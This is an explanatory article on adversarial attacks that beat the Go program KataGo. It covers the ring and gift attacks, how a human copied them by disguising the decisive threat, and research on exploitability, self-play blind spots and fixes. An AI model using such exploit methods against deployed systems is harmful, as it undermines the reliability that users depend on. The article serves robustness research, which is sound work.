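The larger ring was also fairly easy to copy. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The hard part was making the inner group big enough without leaving room for KataGo to invade it or to connect the ring to other stones. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, when it could have forced a seki between the ring and one of the groups outside it. That would have given it enough time to capture another surrounding group. It didn't force the seki, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

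The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo did not search. He prepared three places where KataGo might offer stones, and left it as few threats as possible elsewhere, because a threat he had to answer would change the board and make the recapture legal. When KataGo first offered two stones, at move 177, he declined them because it could threaten four of his stones. He accepted gifts at moves 193 and 215, which brought two dead groups back to life, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits all failed. He could set up the positions, but KataGo never offered the stones.

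The ring with the nearly fixed inner shape was the hardest to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with it at 512 visits, because KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. In the game he won, he tried to hide the threat to the ring behind another threat.

### A threat to the tail

By move 266 of that game, Pelrine, playing Black, had nearly surrounded KataGo's ring and completed the shape inside it. A tail of white stones extended from the ring. He used moves 273 and 275 to make sure his own stones would not run short of liberties. Then, at move 277, he threatened to cut off the tail and also filled liberties of the ring.

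The threat to the tail was large and easy to see, but connecting the tail would have been a mistake because Black could then have captured the entire ring. KataGo correctly left the tail undefended and played elsewhere, apparently for this reason. Someone watching only the tail might have called this a blunder.

Pelrine captured the tail at move 279. KataGo was still well ahead as long as the ring survived, and it could save the ring by capturing part of the inner group. Instead, it played elsewhere again at move 280, which this time was a mistake. Pelrine filled another liberty at move 281, and KataGo could no longer capture the inner group in time. KataGo resigned after 290 moves.

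According to Pelrine, the decisive threat to the ring has to look like a move with another purpose. Cutting off the tail was so valuable that Black would have wanted to play there even if the ring had been safe. The local fight could therefore seem to be over after the capture, although the capture had also brought the ring closer to death. KataGo's search may then have neglected Black's next move against the ring.

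This is plausible, but one success after so many failures does not show that the tail made the difference. KataGo chose the wrong move at the critical point even with 4,096 visits, so its mistake at 512 was not just bad luck. But the computer adversary that Pelrine was copying wins without this kind of double threat. It may be using other blind spots it found by running KataGo's network, which Pelrine could not do during the game. A direct test would be to remove the tail, keep the ring's liberties the same and see whether KataGo finds the saving move more often.

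The trick would be familiar to any strong player. People also overlook a second threat when the first is large enough to explain the opponent's move. However, a strong player would not misjudge the ring so badly in the first place.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo had just begun to release a larger and stronger series, but the researchers would have had to rework their software to run it. According to KataGo's training site, two more strong networks, developed with help from the company ZhiziGo, followed in March and April 2026.

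The largest change came on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin Jin-seo's last game, when the KataGo project released its first official version that could run transformers. The project added transformers to its main training run on 25 August and prepared to use them for self-play. Its strongest rated network is now a transformer. In September the developers wrote that the new networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

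No one appears to have published a test of the ring or gift attacks against KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks, whether convolutional or transformer. The earlier transformer experiments are a poor guide to the new networks, because Tseng and colleagues' program had no ring positions in its training, while KataGo's developers have spent years adding them. The new networks may well resist the known attacks. A useful test would have to include an adversary retrained against the new network, since the May 2023 network also looked safe until Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary.

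## What the failures show about learning by self-play and search

A Go program's rating comes from its results against opponents that are trying to play well. An adversary doesn't need to play well and looks only for mistakes that one program will make. Self-play reliably raises a program's rating but gives it little practice against adversaries. Researchers have found similar gaps in much simpler games, including tic-tac-toe.

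### Exploitability

In game theory, a player's exploitability measures how badly it can do against the worst possible opponent. That opponent plays a best response, which is the strategy that does best against that particular player. Exploitability is the amount a best response gains over the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest. This gains an average of 0.25 per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Someone who plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

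On the same scale, the value of Go is also 0 if the players take each colour equally often. An attacker that wins a share $w$ of its games therefore shows that its victim's exploitability is at least

$$2w - 1$$

For the cyclic attack on KataGo, this gives about 0.95 at 4,096 visits and 0.44 at 10 million. The maximum is 1.

Exploitability, taken literally, hardly distinguishes one Go program from another. Suppose a program always gives the same reply in the same position, and loses from a winning start in a single line of play. A best response would follow that line every time, so the program's exploitability would be 1 even if it beat every other opponent. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, since nobody can calculate perfect play in a game as complex as Go. They therefore also measured how much computation it took to find one.

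### Ideal self-play and real self-play

An idealised form of self-play would drive exploitability to zero. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses an exact best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

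Training a program like KataGo moves its network a little towards the choices of a search that uses the same network for both sides. If the network evaluates a threatened ring as safe, the search finds no benefit in attacking or defending it. An exact best response would include the capture, however long the preparation took, but these programs don't calculate exact best responses. A slightly improved version of the current program is unlikely to find the capture, because surrounding the ring takes many moves that seem to gain nothing until near the end.

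Training against only the latest version can also make a program cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Fictitious play avoids this by training against the average of all earlier strategies.

### An attack on AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested a replica of AlphaZero using much the same method as the KataGo attacks. A trained attacker may not find the best response, so its results give only a lower bound on exploitability.

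They tested the method on small versions of Goofspiel, a card game with bidding, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, where the best possible result can be calculated exactly. The opponents' strategies came from ten rounds of an algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium. The attacker achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the best possible result.

Two versions of AlphaZero for Go differed in how they learned to estimate the value of a position. One won only 23.25 per cent of the games between them, which makes it about 207 Elo points weaker. But the attacker won only about 20 per cent of its games against this version, compared with about 40 per cent against the stronger one. Choosing the program that wins a match can therefore mean choosing the one that is easier to attack. This doesn't show that stronger programs are generally easier to exploit, because the comparison covers only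 one pair of programs and the attacker's win rates are lower bounds on how exploitable each one is.

The attacker did much better when it trained against AlphaZero at 1 playout per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a success rate of around 90 per cent with this training. Wang and colleagues read the detailed results as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The result is useful because a separate team found a weakness in a different program, although AlphaZero used far less search than KataGo did in its heaviest defeats.

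### Adversary, KataGo and amateur

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, so a single rating can't describe it. A 97.3 per cent score against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 Elo points above it, although even novices beat the adversary.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) had argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that such cycles become rarer as players improve. They compared a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end, so skill should matter more than style among the strongest players.

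"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In the proof, each player uses stones on one half of the board to signal a number to the other. They then play out the result that their strategies fixed in advance for that pair of numbers. Nobody would play this way to win, so these strategies belong in the wide middle of the spinning top. The proof doesn't show whether the upper end is narrow.

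Czarnecki and colleagues based this on experiments with nine games. They typically created about 1,000 programs per game by varying the search depth and the random choices, including some programs that tried to lose. The Go programs played on a 3×3 board, which has no room for the kind of fight that defeats KataGo, and none was trained to beat a particular program. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 online games of Chinese chess, with the most cycles at middle ratings. These were ordinary games, so they don't show what a specialised attacker could do either.

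The simplest version of the theory sorts strategies into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy in a lower one. Any cycle must therefore lie within a single layer. The triangle around KataGo conflicts with this version because KataGo, the adversary and a novice would all belong to the same layer.

A looser version groups strategies into Nash clusters. The top cluster contains the strategies a player would need to mix to be unexploitable, and repeating the calculation without them gives the next cluster. Suppose the only choices are KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary, and a novice who always beats the adversary and always loses to KataGo. The best mixture is 34 per cent KataGo, 34 per cent adversary and 32 per cent novice, so all three are in the top cluster.

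The theory could still be right about play close to perfection. A perfect player that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone, so it could not lose overall to a specialist. KataGo may be far stronger than the best humans and still be too far from perfect play for the cycles to have disappeared.

Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that cycles can cause more trouble for learning programs than for people. They pointed to weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. They recommend training against a varied population of opponents, and proved that if the population contains a complete Nash cluster, any new strategy that beats every member belongs to a higher cluster. But nobody can list such a cluster for full-sized Go, and a population of programs that all misjudge rings would not provide the missing experience.

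### Positions that training rarely reaches

As a program improves, it stops making the moves that lead to some positions in self-play, so its network gets little further correction on those positions.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, tested an AlphaZero program on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. The program quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent. Yet its value estimates were sometimes badly wrong, and it confidently predicted a loss in some won positions. The errors were largest in positions that it had seen rarely or never in training.

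In many of these positions the policy chose the winning move even though the value predicted a loss. AlphaZero's training corrects each output separately and doesn't require them to agree. The problem was hard to see because the search found good moves anyway. Grupen and colleagues then made the program choose some of its training moves using the value estimates, and added rotated, reflected or colour-reversed positions where those estimates were least consistent. Across tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it and Connect Four, this reduced the error on unfamiliar positions by up to 50 per cent.

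Even positions that occur in training may be recorded with the wrong result, because a lost position counts as a win if the opponent misses a winning reply. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, a July 2026 study, used an exact solver to count these cases in Connect Four. In 117 of the 814 positions where the player to move was losing, or 14.4 per cent, that player went on to win. Similarly, if a self-play opponent in Go fails to capture a vulnerable ring, the game becomes evidence that the ring was safe.

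### Champions and experts

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion wins from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the right move in any legal position, including those a good player would avoid. By these definitions, KataGo is close to being a champion but isn't an expert.

Researchers tested an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can tell who is winning by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two ones in every column, so the player to move loses. If the last heap has 7 counters instead, that player wins by removing one from it.

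Neural networks have trouble learning this odd-or-even rule because part of a position gives no clue to the answer. If one Nim heap is hidden, the others may give no information about who is winning, whereas most of a Go board usually gives a fair idea of the result. With many heaps, the value network did no better than guessing and the policy gave the search no useful guidance, so self-play stopped improving the program. It became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps, although Zhou and Riis had expected such a program to handle more than 50.

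Rings in Go have something in common with Nim, since one connecting stone can change KataGo's whole evaluation. But KataGo learned to judge most groups correctly, while the Nim program never learned the general rule. Zhou and Riis therefore provide a clear case of self-play failing to discover a simple rule, but not direct evidence about why KataGo misjudges rings.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares the program's play with a solver's, which is closer to KataGo's situation. In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 78.5 per cent of the time, but it played none of its 60 games without a mistake. Its first error typically came within the first two moves. In 56 positions reached by random moves, its accuracy fell to 58.9 per cent. The same program played no flawless games on either of the two larger Chomp boards.

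The study then added solver-approved moves to the training. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program now played all 60 games perfectly, but from random positions on that board it still chose correctly only 29 times out of 35. In Connect Four, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent, but the program still did not play a perfect game. These tests used three training runs and small samples of random positions, and the study says its findings may not extend beyond these two games.

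### Restarting self-play from mistakes

If ordinary games visit the difficult positions too rarely, training can start from those positions instead. KataGo's developers do this with examples written by hand. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated the choice by looking for positions with high regret. They define regret as roughly the squared difference between the program's evaluation and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game.

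For example, if a program keeps its evaluation at 0.98, the regret is (0.98 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0004 if it wins and (0.98 + 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 3.9, if it loses. An additional network output ranks positions from the games and the search by likely regret. The program keeps a list of the positions with the highest likely regret and starts half of its training games from them.

On 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, programs trained with regret-based restarts were on average 77 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero and 89 points stronger than programs that restarted from randomly chosen saved positions. Tsai and colleagues also continued training a 9×9 Go program that already won 69.3 per cent of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. Regret-based restarts raised its win rate to 78.2 per cent, while the two other training methods left it at about 70.

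The average regret of saved 9×9 Go positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the list to 0.296 when they left it, so the program learned from the positions it revisited. But the method can miss mistakes that both sides make. If KataGo rates a vulnerable ring as safe and its self-play opponent never captures it, the result agrees with the evaluation and the regret stays close to zero. An adversary that captured the ring would reveal the error, and the program could then get more practice by restarting from such positions.

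Tsai and colleagues say their method improves robustness, but they measured playing strength and regret, not resistance to a trained attacker. The studies of tic-tac-toe, Nim, Connect Four and Chomp likewise show where programs make mistakes, but only the best-response work on AlphaZero tested whether an opponent could learn to exploit them.

### Did KataGo learn a near-copy of a Go concept?

If David Wu's double-counting explanation of the ring attack is right, the network learned an approximation of liberty counting that was only as accurate as its training games required. A person who knows what a liberty is can count the liberties of any group, whatever its shape.

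The tests with broken rings are the best evidence for this explanation. It also accounts for the attack's success against different programs, since large, vulnerable rings were rare in the games they all learned from.

Nobody has found the suspected double counting inside the network. Researchers could test the idea by training a version that receives exact counts of liberties and eyes for every group, however large. If that version still misjudged ring-shaped groups as badly, double counting would be a poor explanation.

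The gift attack is also hard to explain as a counting error, since it depends on the superko rule. A broader version of the near-copy explanation covers both attacks, because in each case the network would be using a rule of thumb that works in almost all of its training games. But almost any mistake could count as support for this broader version.

### Will more training fix it?

One could see the attacks as a curiosity, because no program had much reason to study rings until recently, and KataGo has learned to resist every specific version its developers trained it against. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary against the repaired KataGo took more computation for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. They thought it plausible that, with much more training against such attacks, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical.

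The later results don't show steady progress towards that point. The first repair made KataGo harder to beat than the original victim, but retrained adversaries won more often at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network than against the May 2023 one, and more often again against the May 2024 network. The compute used to train these adversaries did not rise as a share of the victim's training compute.

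Comparing how much compute each attack needed isn't entirely fair, because the adversaries were trained differently and later ones could benefit from earlier discoveries. Still, if attacks needed a growing share of the victim's training compute to reach the same win rate, that would be good evidence that training was solving the problem, while repeated attacks on new networks that took little compute would be evidence against it. KataGo has already trained on many examples of the weakness and still failed on variations that amateurs could handle, so for now it seems too optimistic to blame the weakness on a few missing examples.

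### Is this a weakness of deep learning in general?

Image classifiers also fail on inputs designed to mislead them, although they don't learn by self-play or use tree search. Wang and colleagues connect their work to these failures. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in a Go program with a transformer, but this wasn't enough to prevent such failures. Together, this evidence is the best argument that the problem goes beyond one Go program or network design.

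The comparison is limited because the ring attack is a visible strategy that people can learn, not a tiny change to an input. In both kinds of failure, training gives good results on typical inputs without ensuring them on all inputs, but the failures may have different internal causes.

Deep learning isn't the only possible source of such weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues also attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot, a poker program that uses counterfactual regret minimisation to approach a Nash equilibrium. Their attacker won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Slumbot learns differently from AlphaZero, but it also has to approximate the solution of an enormous game, and the attacker could exploit the errors in that approximation.

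A strong test of the broader claim would be to train neural programs with different methods and attack them with comparable budgets. Wang and colleagues suggest training against populations of opponents and using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, including one used in the board game Stratego. If one of these programs matched KataGo's strength and resisted repeated attacks, the weakness would look more like a result of ordinary self-play than an unavoidable feature of deep learning.

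### What Go supports about other AI systems

Wang and colleagues conclude that making a system more capable doesn't reliably make it robust. They expected KataGo to be an unusually hard target because it played far above human level, searched ahead before each move and had trained in a game where opponents try to beat each other. Its failure made them expect weaknesses in many other systems. They say similar failures could do serious harm in automated financial trading and self-driving vehicles.

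Go provides strong evidence that good average performance can hide severe, repeatable mistakes. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Years of successful use were therefore poor evidence that they didn't exist.

The Go results tell us much less about how common such failures are elsewhere. The attackers could play huge numbers of games against an unchanging opponent, with exact rules and no penalty for losing. They also had hundreds of moves in which to set up one decisive mistake. An attacker who has only a few attempts, or whose target changes after each failure, may find the task much harder. But a system that acts without search lacks a protection that helped KataGo, though it didn't fully protect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable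 and propose testing strong systems in other games and settings.
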